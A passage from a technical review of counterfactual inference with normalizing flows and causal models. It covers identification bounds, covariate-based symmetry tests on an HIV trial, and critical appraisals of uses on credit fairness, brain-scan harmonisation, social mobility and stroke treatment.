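In the other test case, a random neural network, trained to be invertible, produced a two-component outcome from the parent and two uniform noise terms. The models were generative adversarial networks, which are trained to generate data that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real data. The rival's fit, as measured by the discriminator, stayed about the same until the normalised disagreement reached about 1, then deteriorated. Predicting that the intervention changes nothing would also give an error of 1 in this system, so a model of this kind could be wrong by as much as the whole effect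 of the intervention.

The worst case can be much larger in other systems. In the earlier example with two outcome components, treatment changes the outcome by an average squared distance of 0.54. Rotating the treated patients' noise by 180° changes the counterfactuals by 16, so a perfect search would find a normalised disagreement of about 30.

If the search finds a rival model that fits the data but gives very different counterfactuals, the data don't settle which counterfactuals are right. Finding no such rival is weaker evidence, because the optimiser may have missed one and the search covers only models of the chosen design. For example, even if the mirror model from earlier were true, two well-fitted increasing flows would agree on the shift model's answers.

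### Intervals instead of single answers

An analyst who doubts that a mechanism is monotone can report every answer that a weaker assumption allows. Take the earlier drug that raises the recovery rate from 40% to 70%, and let h be the share of all patients who would recover only without it. The chance that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with the drug is

(0.3 + h) / 0.6

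A rising flow assumes h = 0 and returns 50%. If the drug harms at most 10% of patients, the answer lies between 50% and 67%. Raising that limit to 30%, the highest value the two recovery rates allow, widens the interval to between 50% and 100%. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) develops this idea for causal assumptions in general. The user sets the largest share of cases that may violate an assumption, and raising this limit never narrows the interval.

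The monotone answer is at an endpoint of the interval here, and the same can happen in longer causal chains. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) derives such intervals for Markovian models whose variables have finitely many values. One example is a chain of three yes-or-no variables, which we can read as a cooling fault, high pressure and a reactor shutdown. Pressure is high 60% of the time after a fault and 30% of the time without one. The reactor shuts down 80% of the time under high pressure and 20% of the time otherwise. Suppose all three events happened and we want to know whether repairing the fault would have prevented the shutdown.

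- Without the fault, pressure would still have been high with a probability of at most 0.3/0.6 = 50%.
- At normal pressure, the reactor would still have shut down with a probability of at most 0.2/0.8 = 25%.
- The reactor would therefore have shut down anyway with a probability of at most 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 62.5%.

The probability that the repair would have prevented the shutdown is thus between 37.5% and 100%. For every value in this interval, some Markovian model fits the data and gives that value. If high pressure and shutdowns both respond monotonically to their causes, the probability is exactly 37.5%, so a monotone model would give the lowest probability the data allow.

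In a larger example with five variables, Zhou and Sun add monotonicity assumptions one mechanism at a time. The treatment affects the outcome directly and through two intermediate variables, each with three levels.

| Mechanisms assumed to be monotone | Effect of the treatment in the observed case |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200 to 1.000 |
| Outcome | 0.200 to 0.800 |
| Intermediate variables | 0.200 to 0.570 |
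| Both | 0.200 to 0.452 |

The assumption about the intermediate variables narrows the interval most, so a user with limited time should examine it most closely. The calculation needs a complete record of the case. If a value is missing, the noise terms of different mechanisms can become dependent given the rest of the record, and the bounds no longer apply.

For continuous outcomes, *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) bounds some features of the whole population. It compares the pairing of outcomes that preserves everyone's rank with the one that reverses it. If outcomes are bounded, these pairings give the smallest and largest possible average squared individual effect. In the shift and mirror example, the average effect is 1, and the standard deviation of individual effects could be anything from 0 (shift) to 0.58 (mirror).

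Kawakami and Tian consider a reversal plausible for programmes such as remedial education, which mostly helps weaker students. But the ranking reverses only if the weaker students end up ahead of the stronger ones. Merely narrowing the gap leaves the ranking unchanged.

According to *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026), assuming instead that treatment never lowers anyone's outcome tightens the bounds on the probability that a treatment was necessary for an outcome, but still does not usually determine that probability.

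### Limiting the curvature of the mechanism

The interval for a single case with a continuous outcome can be useless. In *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel consider a yes-or-no treatment and an outcome with a limited range. If the mechanism has two or more noise terms, a patient's expected outcome under the other treatment can lie anywhere in that range, however smooth the mechanism is.

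A contour map shows why. If the two noise terms are uniform between 0 and 1, each patient is a point in a square. Treated and untreated outcomes each have a map of this square, with height representing the outcome. The area between two contour lines is the share of patients with outcomes between those two heights. The data determine these areas but not the shapes of the lines. From an untreated patient's outcome, we know which contour of the untreated map the patient is on, but not where along it. The patient's expected outcome with treatment is the average height of the treated map along that line.

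Suppose the outcome is u₁ + u₂ − 1 without treatment and u₁ − u₂ + 1 with it. An untreated patient with an outcome of 0 lies on the diagonal u₁ + u₂ = 1. Along this diagonal, the treated outcome rises steadily from 0 to 2 and averages 1, the value a monotone flow would also predict. Melnychuk and colleagues then bend the treated map's contours above height 1 without changing the areas between them. The new map fits the data equally well, but the average along the diagonal becomes 1.114.

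More bending moves the answer further. In the extreme case, the lowest part of the treated map becomes a thin tongue that surrounds almost the whole line, and the expected outcome approaches the minimum. A thin tongue turns sharply at its tip, so the *curvature sensitivity model* limits the curvature of every contour to κ. No contour can then turn more sharply than a circle of radius 1/κ, so a tongue must be large enough to contain such a circle, whose area is π/κ². The lowest 1% of treated outcomes could surround the line only if κ were at least 18. Raising κ widens the interval, but any finite κ keeps it away from the ends of the range.

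Even κ = 0, which makes every contour straight, does not give a single answer, because the lines can run in different directions on the two maps. Let p be the patient's percentile among untreated outcomes, as a number between 0 and 1, and let q = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. By an informal geometric argument, Melnychuk and colleagues find that the interval runs from the smallest to the largest of four numbers:

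- the treated outcome at the same percentile, p
- the treated outcome at the opposite percentile, 1 − p
- the average of the lowest share q of treated outcomes
- the average of the highest share q of treated outcomes

The table applies this formula when outcomes are standard normal with and without treatment.

| Untreated outcome | Monotone flow | Straight contours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.12 to 1.12 |
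| 2 | 2 | −2.10 to 2.10 |

For a patient with an unusual outcome, the interval is wide even under the strictest limit. It also contains the answers for both preserved and reversed ranks, so we cannot use it to tell which is right.

Melnychuk and colleagues estimate the intervals with two normalizing flows, one for each treatment. Because each flow needs as many outputs as noise terms, they add an artificial second outcome. The training objective combines the likelihood, a term that pushes the patient's counterfactual up or down, and a penalty on curvature. The method resembles the search for a rival model, but targets one patient at a time. In simulations with 1,000 cases per treatment, stronger curvature penalties moved the bounds towards the answers given by increasing and decreasing mechanisms, while weaker penalties moved them towards the full range.

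The method is hard to use in practice. Nobody knows what penalty strength corresponds to a given κ, or how to compute the exact bounds for comparison, even for normally distributed outcomes. When the outcome distribution had several peaks, some training runs failed to bend the contours, and the estimated interval was too narrow. Users would also have to choose κ, which describes how nonlinearly the hidden causes interact with the treatment, and few doctors could estimate it.

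### What covariates add

Without further measurements of the patients, we learn very little from a trial about how a patient's outcome under one treatment relates to the same patient's outcome under another. In *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population*, Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025) ask whether a treatment helps some participants and harms others in trials with a yes-or-no outcome. For a trial of 30 people, half of them treated, they consider tests that raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The best such test has a 31% chance of detecting one particular mixture, 18 people harmed and 12 helped, but it never detects 17 harmed and 13 helped. Averaged over similar mixtures, the chance of detection never exceeds 12.6%, whatever the size of the trial.

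Covariates can help. Suppose that half of the patients in the drug example have a mild form of the disease and half a severe form:

| Form of the disease | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% | 78% |
| Severe | 20% | 62% |

Let a be the chance of recovering with the drug for patients who would recover without it, and b the chance for those who would not. Assume that a and b are the same for mild and severe disease. The table then gives two equations:

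0.6a + 0.4b = 0.78  
0.2a + 0.8b = 0.62

The solution is a = 0.94 and b = 0.54. The drug would harm 6% of the patients who would recover without it, and an untreated patient who did not recover would have had a 54% chance of recovering with the drug. The answer is now a single number, and it doesn't require assuming that the drug never harms anyone.

The new assumption may also be false. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) makes an assumption of this kind, and lets users specify how much a and b differ between groups and recalculate the answer.

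### The symmetry group

Braun and colleagues apply a similar idea to continuous outcomes with any number of components in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*. Let V be the covariates, A the treatment and U the noise. They make four assumptions:

1. The covariates carry information about the noise but do not affect the outcome in any other way, so Y = f(A, U).
2. Among cases with the same covariates, the treatment is independent of the noise.
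3. For each treatment, the mechanism is invertible, and both it and its inverse are smooth. The noise therefore has as many dimensions as the outcome.
4. Every treatment occurs at every covariate value.

The covariates do not have to influence the treatment, so a randomised trial with informative baseline measurements is as useful as observational data.

The covariates are not inputs to the mechanism, so the same counterfactual map T applies to all patients. T must turn the distribution of untreated outcomes into the distribution of treated outcomes at every value of V. Each new value adds a constraint, unless the outcomes have the same distribution there as at other values.

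Suppose a rival model fits the data equally well and has the counterfactual map T̃. Use T̃ to go from untreated to treated outcomes, then use T to go back. This round trip may move individual points, but it leaves the distribution of untreated outcomes unchanged at every covariate value. Every rival map therefore has the form

T̃ = T ∘ M

meaning that we apply M and then T, where M is a smooth invertible map that preserves all of those distributions. Conversely, each such M gives a rival model that fits the data. Applying two of these maps in a row, or reversing one, gives another map of the same kind, so they form what mathematicians call a group. Braun and colleagues call it the *symmetry group*. If its only member is the map that leaves every point in place, the data determine every counterfactual.

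They illustrate this with an outcome that has two components. The noise U consists of two independent standard normal numbers, and Y = U without treatment. In one version, the treated outcome is

y₁ = 1.59u₁ + 0.59u₂  
y₂ = 0.59u₁ + 1.29u₂

The plane is divided into equal sectors, like slices of a cake, and the covariate V records which sector contains a noisy copy of U. The table shows the possible counterfactuals for an untreated patient with the outcome (1, 1).

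| Sectors | What V records | Symmetries | Possible counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Infinitely many | Every point in the plane |
| 2 | Right or left half | No change, or reversing the sign of u₂ | (2.18, 1.88) and (1.00, −0.70) |
| 4 | Right, top, left or bottom quarter | No change | (2.18, 1.88) |

With two sectors, a higher u₁ makes it more likely that the copy is in the right half, while u₂ makes no difference. A symmetry must preserve these probabilities, so it cannot change u₁. It must also preserve the normal distribution of u₂ at each value of u₁, and the only smooth invertible maps that do so leave u₂ unchanged or reverse its sign. With four sectors, the covariate carries information about both dimensions, which rules out the reversal.

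Braun and colleagues also prove that the covariate condition in the backdoor theorem of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues is enough when the treatment has finitely many values, such as taking a drug or not.

### One test for an assumed class

The same constraints can expose a wrong model. Braun and colleagues prove that an outcome function h is consistent with the data exactly when the noise it recovers is independent of the treatment at each covariate value:

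h⁻¹(A, Y) ⊥ A | V

In a randomised trial, an analyst can check a class of models, such as triangular monotone maps, as follows:

1. Choose a noise distribution and fit one map from the class to each treatment group, without using the covariates.
2. Run the maps backwards to recover the noise of every patient.
3. Among patients with the same covariates, compare the recovered noise between the treatment groups.

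Fitting the maps makes the noise distributions of the two treatment groups match overall, even if the class of maps is wrong. It does not force them to match among patients with the same covariates. The flow's inputs should therefore exclude the covariates, because a flexible flow that received them would make the noise match at every covariate value, and the test would always pass.

The shift and mirror models show how the test works. An increasing flow fitted to data from either model recovers the noise as y for a treated case and y + 1 for an untreated one. Suppose the mirror model is true and an earlier measurement shows whether u is above 0.5. Among cases with u above 0.5, the recovered noise averages 0.75 for treated cases but 0.25 for untreated ones. This mismatch shows that the flow is wrong, even though it fits the outcomes in both treatment groups perfectly.

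Braun and colleagues measured the power of the test in the four-sector simulation, using the exact maps instead of estimated ones. When the assumed class was correct, the test rejected it about 5% of the time, as intended. When the true mechanism first reversed the sign of u₂, the test almost always rejected the triangular class, even with 500 cases and a fairly weak covariate. The test needed more data or a more informative covariate to reject optimal transport when the true mechanism was triangular, because those two maps are much more alike.

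### The HIV trial

Braun and colleagues then applied the test to ACTG 175, the HIV trial from the earlier sections, with 532 patients on zidovudine alone and 522 who also took didanosine. As covariates, they used CD4 and CD8 counts before treatment. They divided each count into low, middle and high, which gave nine groups, each with 30 to 89 patients per treatment.

For the triangular maps, they fitted one autoregressive spline flow per treatment to half of the patients, used these flows to recover the noise of the other half, and then swapped the halves. They computed the optimal transport maps by matching patients to points from a normal distribution. The test compared the average recovered noise between treatments in each of the nine groups and combined the differences into one p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the map were consistent with the data.

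| Map | p-value |
|---|---|
| Triangular, CD4 first | 0.92 |
| Triangular, CD8 first | 0.85 |
| Optimal transport | 0.90 |
| Optimal transport, with one noise component reversed for the combination group | Below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ |

All three standard maps passed. The covariates decisively rule out the reversed map, which the outcomes alone could not do. The trial could not have provided this evidence about how the outcomes are paired without the baseline counts.

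The researchers rotated the recovered noise of the combination group by various angles to find out how large an error the test could miss. The test did not reject rotations of up to 10°. It rejected rotations of 15°, except in one direction for the triangular map with CD8 first. It rejected rotations of 30° or more with p-values below 10⁻⁸. A rotation of 10° moves the noise by 0.17 standard deviations for a patient one standard deviation from the centre, and by 0.35 for a patient two standard deviations from it.

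At most one of the rotations that passed can be consistent with the full distribution of the data. If two of them were, rotating by the difference between their angles would be a symmetry. Repeating that rotation would give other consistent maps, including some at angles that the test rejected. The other small rotations therefore passed because the test was not sensitive enough.

The same explanation applies to the three standard maps. They give different counterfactuals, so they cannot all be right, but their differences are equivalent to rotating one treatment group's noise relative to the other's by less than 7°. Only this relative rotation matters to the test, because rotating both groups' noise by the same angle does not change any counterfactual.

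Passing the test therefore does not show that a map is the true one. The test compared only averages, so it could miss a map that gets the spread of the noise wrong. The study of rotations does not show how well the test detects other kinds of error, and the researchers had to check reflections separately. Passing also does not confirm that the baseline counts affect the later counts only through the patient's underlying immune state. If the baseline counts also affect the later counts directly, the test can pass a wrong map or fail a right one.

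The test also assumes that a patient's noise would be the same under the other treatment. Suppose a cell count is the sum of a stable level, which the baseline measurement reveals, and a temporary fluctuation that would have been different under the other treatment. If the drug doesn't change the distribution of counts, a flow learns to predict that each patient's count would be the same under either treatment. The flow passes the test however large the trial is, because the noise it recovers has the same distribution under both treatments in every covariate group. But for a patient with a stable level of 0 and an observed value of 2, the flow predicts 2 under the other treatment, while the true counterfactual is 0 on average.

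## Uses on real data and how they were checked

Researchers have used conditional flows and closely related models to study loans, brain scans, careers and strokes. Nobody knew the true counterfactuals in any of these cases, so each study relied on some other check.

| Use | Causal question | Kind of answer | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Would a classifier treat the same applicant differently if their sex were different? | Individual counterfactuals, then averaged | The same flow |
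| Brain scans | What would a person's measurements have been at another scanning site? | Individual counterfactuals | Accuracy of predictions from the adjusted data |
| Careers | How do family background and education affect later status and income? | Average effects | Earlier analyses of the same data |
| Strokes | How much does removing the clot raise the chance of a good recovery? | Average effects among similar patients | A randomised trial |

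### Auditing credit classifiers

German Credit is a dataset of 1,000 loans that researchers often use to study fairness. Javaloy and colleagues fitted a causal normalizing flow to seven features of the applicants, using the four-block partial graph described earlier. They then trained classifiers to predict whether each loan was a good risk.

A classifier is *counterfactually fair* if its decision would stay the same had the applicant's sex, and everything that sex affects, been different. Javaloy and colleagues define unfairness as the average over applicants of

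P(good | do(sex = 1), applicant) − P(good | do(sex = 0), applicant)

where "good" is the classifier's decision and the flow generates the applicant's features under each intervention. The table shows percentages, averaged over five splits of the data, for logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), another standard classifier.

| Inputs to the classifier | Accuracy, logistic | Unfairness, logistic | Accuracy, SVM | Unfairness, SVM |
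|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 67.00 | 5.84 | 69.50 | 6.65 |
| All features except sex | 66.75 | 2.81 | 71.00 | 2.78 |
| Only features that sex does not affect | 54.75 | 0.00 | 59.25 | 0.00 |
| The flow's noise terms, except the one for sex | 66.50 | 0.00 | 69.75 | 0.00 |

The classifiers in the last row have no measured unfairness and are about as accurate as those that use all the features. But the flow that measured their unfairness also supplied their inputs. When the flow changes an applicant's sex, it keeps all the other noise terms fixed, so the classifier receives the same inputs and makes the same decision, and the measured unfairness would be zero even with an untrained flow.

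The formula also averages out individual differences, because its average over all applicants equals the average effect of sex on the classifier's decision. Suppose the true mechanism reverses ranks, so that a man at the 80th percentile of some feature would have been at the 20th as a woman. A classifier that uses the percentile could approve him as a man and reject him as a woman, yet have a measured unfairness of zero because it approves equal shares of men and women overall.

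The dataset also has severe coding errors in its widely used version, according to the notes for a corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). The widely used version has a single variable for sex and marital status, in which single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it. An intervention on "sex" is therefore partly an intervention on marital status. The data contain 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, so calling every loan good would be right 70% of the time. Only one of the eight classifiers did better, by one percentage point.

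*Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow* (2024) reports that individual unfairness on German Credit fell from 9% to 0%, while accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.8%. A better flow cannot fix how that dataset codes sex, however. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) uses causal normalizing flows for the broader question of what treatment a person would have received if a sensitive attribute had been different. It carries out two interventions in causal order to follow the effect along particular causal paths.

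### Removing differences between scanners

Brain measurements depend partly on the scanner and its settings, so a model trained at one hospital often works poorly at another. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2021), in *Harmonization with Flow-based Causal Inference*, tried to remove differences between sites by estimating what each person's measurements would have been at a single site.

One study used 6,921 MRI scans and reduced each one to the volumes of 145 brain regions. In its causal graph, sex, age and scanning site all affect these volumes. A conditional flow computes each person's counterfactual volumes at a different site, with sex and age unchanged.

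To check the result, they trained a model at one site to predict age and tested it at three others. The table shows the average error in years. ComBat++ is a version of a standard method that shifts and rescales each site's measurements.

| Test site | Raw data | ComBat++ | Spline flow | Model trained at the test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore study, 1.5-tesla scanner | 7.21 | 7.00 | 6.92 | 6.77 |
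| UK Biobank | 7.27 | 6.71 | 6.44 | 6.14 |
| SHIP, a German study | 17.14 | 16.21 | 15.68 | 11.36 |

The flow had the lowest error of the harmonisation methods at every test site, but the p-values for its advantage ranged from 0.06 to 0.41, so chance could explain it. Age prediction is also a weak test of whether the harmonised volumes are right for each individual, because it could have worked just as well if the flow had replaced each person's volumes with those of someone else of the same age and sex.

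A second test, on Alzheimer's disease, is more informative. The causal graph does not include the diagnosis, so the noise has to carry any signs of disease from one site to the other. Between two phases of the ADNI study, the flow raised classification accuracy from 71.9% to 73.7% in one direction and from 70.4% to 73.3% in the other. Wang and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁵ for the flow's advantage over the other methods. Those p-values are hard to reconcile with the results in the first direction, where the flow led the next-best method by only 0.7 points and the standard deviations across five folds were above 4 points.

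They argue that the flow preserves unrecorded characteristics, such as disease, as noise. It can do this within a site, but it assumes the noise has the same distribution at every site. Suppose half the people at one site have Alzheimer's disease and almost nobody at another does. The flow would treat the smaller brain volumes at the first site as an effect of the scanner, and converting them to the second site would make the patients look healthier.

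Wang and colleagues' evaluation relies on prediction accuracy. Scanning the same people at both sites within a few days would test the counterfactuals much more directly, because changing scanners does not change the brain.

### Social mobility

*Deep Learning With DAGs* (Balgi, Daoud and colleagues, 2024) uses flows in place of the linear equations that sociologists have traditionally used to study careers. The user supplies a graph, and the method models each variable with a monotone network conditioned on that variable's parents in the graph. The paper reanalyses two well-known studies.

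The first, by Blau and Duncan, used a 1962 survey of about 20,000 American men. In the graph, a father's education affects his occupational status and his son's education. The father's status affects the son's education, first job and later job. The son's education affects both jobs, and the first job affects the later one. Balgi and colleagues allow for hidden common causes of the father's education and status, but assume there are no others.

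As in the original study, the flow's estimates showed that the father's status and the son's education both strongly raise the son's later status. The flow also captured nonlinear effects that a linear model would miss. Additional schooling made much less difference to the son's status up to high school than beyond it. The son's education explained much of the effect of the father's status when that status was high, but little when it was low.

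In the second study, Zhou used data on 4,673 Americans to examine whether college makes people's incomes depend less on their parents' incomes. Parental income affects educational expectations and test scores in high school, and all three affect college graduation and adult income. The flow estimated that moving parental income from the first to the third quartile would raise a child's income rank by 0.097 if nobody graduated from college and by 0.077 if everyone did. Sending more people to college would therefore increase mobility only slightly, which agrees with Zhou's conclusion. The effect only through college was 0.003, compared with 0.023 through test scores.

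Some of these averages describe situations that no trial could create, such as a son whose father has a higher status but who gets the education he would have had with his father's original status. If the noise terms are independent, the average outcome in this situation depends only on the fitted distributions, not on whether the mechanisms preserve ranks. Balgi and colleagues can estimate it by drawing an education level under the father's original status, then drawing the son's job given that education and the higher status.

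Another quantity in the second analysis, the average effect of parental income among people who actually graduated, does depend on how the model pairs outcomes. Parental income influences who graduates, so to estimate the effect for this group, we need to know how a different parental income would have changed the same people's education.

Agreement with the original studies supports the calculations, but those studies used the same data and similar causal assumptions. If an unmeasured trait such as motivation affects both education and occupational status, it could make all the analyses wrong. Balgi and colleagues therefore repeated the first analysis with correlated noise terms, as in the sensitivity analysis described earlier. The effect of education flattened only at large correlations, and college still had a strong effect.

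On simulated data, the method's estimates were approximately unbiased with 16,000 or more cases, but the survey in the second study is much smaller. There is no proof yet that the estimates converge to the right values or that the confidence intervals are valid. Some intervals are noticeably lopsided, such as the one from 0.008 to 0.025 around the estimate of 0.023. Computing the intervals for the first study required retraining the flow 600 times, which took 44 hours on a computing cluster.

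### Stroke treatment and a randomised trial

Herzog, Dürr and colleagues (2026) had a better benchmark in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models*. They trained a model on hospital records and compared its predictions with the results of MR CLEAN, a randomised trial of 500 patients. The treatment was thrombectomy, in which doctors mechanically remove a blood clot from the brain. A good outcome meant at most slight disability after three months.

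The model fits one monotone transformation per variable, conditioned on that variable's parents, so it is closely related to a conditional flow. The outcome has seven ordered levels, so its transformation consists of six cut points on a continuous scale. In the graph, the outcome depends on treatment, age, disability before the stroke and stroke severity.

In the full hospital data, 52.6% of treated patients had a good outcome, compared with 60.7% of untreated patients, because doctors mostly treated the more severe strokes. Herzog and colleagues trained the main model on the 1,275 patients whose strokes were severe enough to resemble those in the trial, then used it to predict the trial patients' outcomes with and without thrombectomy.

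| Good outcomes in the trial population | Without thrombectomy | With thrombectomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 38.3% | 49.1% | 10.8 points |
| Observed | 19.1% | 32.6% | 13.5 points |

The predicted benefit is well within the trial's confidence interval of 5.1 to 21.9 points. A model trained on all the hospital patients gave a lower estimate that was also within the interval, even though the raw comparison made thrombectomy look harmful. This is good evidence that adjusting for measured differences between patients removed much of the bias.

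The predicted and observed differences match closely, but the model greatly overestimates the rate of good outcomes in both groups, and these errors mostly cancel in the difference. Herzog and colleagues call the predictions slightly over-optimistic, but the predicted rate without thrombectomy is twice the observed one. The model predicts that thrombectomy multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about 1.55, while the trial found about 2.05. Applied to the trial's actual rate of 19.1% without thrombectomy, the model's odds ratio would imply a benefit of only about 8 percentage points.

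The study's "individualised treatment effects" are averages for patients with the same age, previous disability and stroke severity. The calculation does not use a patient's own outcome, so it involves no abduction. In the model, treatment also has the same effect on the log-odds for everyone. This simplification suits the amount of data, but it means the model could not have predicted benefit from thrombectomy for some types of patient and harm for others.

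Herzog and colleagues also sorted the treated trial patients into five groups by their predicted chance of a good outcome. Groups with higher predictions had more good outcomes. This shows that the model can predict who is likely to recover, but not that it can predict who benefits from treatment, since a young patient with a mild stroke has better prospects with or without it. A direct test would sort patients by predicted benefit and compare outcomes between the two arms of the trial within each group. With 500 patients in five groups, each comparison would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, which is larger than the average benefit.

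### Checking individual counterfactuals

A trial can check average effects because randomisation makes the treatment groups alike before treatment. The comparison also works within any subgroup defined before treatment, such as patients over 70 with severe strokes. But an individual counterfactual also depends on what happened after treatment. To check that patients who scored 5 without a drug would have scored 3 with it, we would have to find the treated patients who would have scored 5 without it, and the trial's records don't identify them.

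In the HIV trial, Braun and colleagues could use baseline measurements to reject a reversed map, but not to choose among the three standard maps.

A *crossover trial* comes closer. Each patient receives both treatments in random order, with a break between them, and researchers compare the second outcome with the one the model predicted from the first. This would quickly show whether a treatment preserves patients' ranks or reverses them. The design cannot work for thrombectomy, because the same stroke cannot be repeated for the second treatment, but it suits chronic conditions and treatments whose effects wear off.

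Even in a crossover trial, the patient's condition may change between the two periods. Suppose temporary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent across periods. A model that correctly predicts each patient's typical change, but starts from a single observed outcome, will predict the second outcome with a root-mean-square error of about 1.4, because both outcomes contain a fluctuation. Averaging eight periods per treatment reduces this error to 0.5. Repeated periods on the same treatment also show how large the fluctuations are, and therefore how much of the error comes from the model. Such a trial tests predictions about a patient's typical response, not about what would have happened on one particular occasion.

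Repeated scans allow a similar check for images. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a diffusion model that uses a person's first brain scan to generate scans at their ages on later visits. The researchers measured ventricle volume in each generated scan. Comparing such volumes with those in the real later scans could expose a model that mixes up patients, which attribute scores cannot do. But the comparison tests a forecast more than a counterfactual, since illness or other events between visits can also change the brain.

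Physical equipment gives researchers more control. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) presents two laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, as testbeds for causal methods. An experimenter could run either device twice, changing only one setting, and measure the remaining noise by repeating runs with identical settings. One configuration of the wind tunnel adjusts its fans to hold the pressure steady, so researchers can also study feedback loops.

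Only a simulator can repeat a case with exactly the same noise, as in the robot and video-streaming experiments described earlier. Researchers often compromise by combining real covariates with simulated outcomes. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025) uses several such benchmarks, including one with 4,802 cases and 82 covariates. These benchmarks provide the true average outcome under each treatment for people with given covariates. To test how a model pairs the two outcomes of an individual case, researchers also have to generate both from a specified mechanism.
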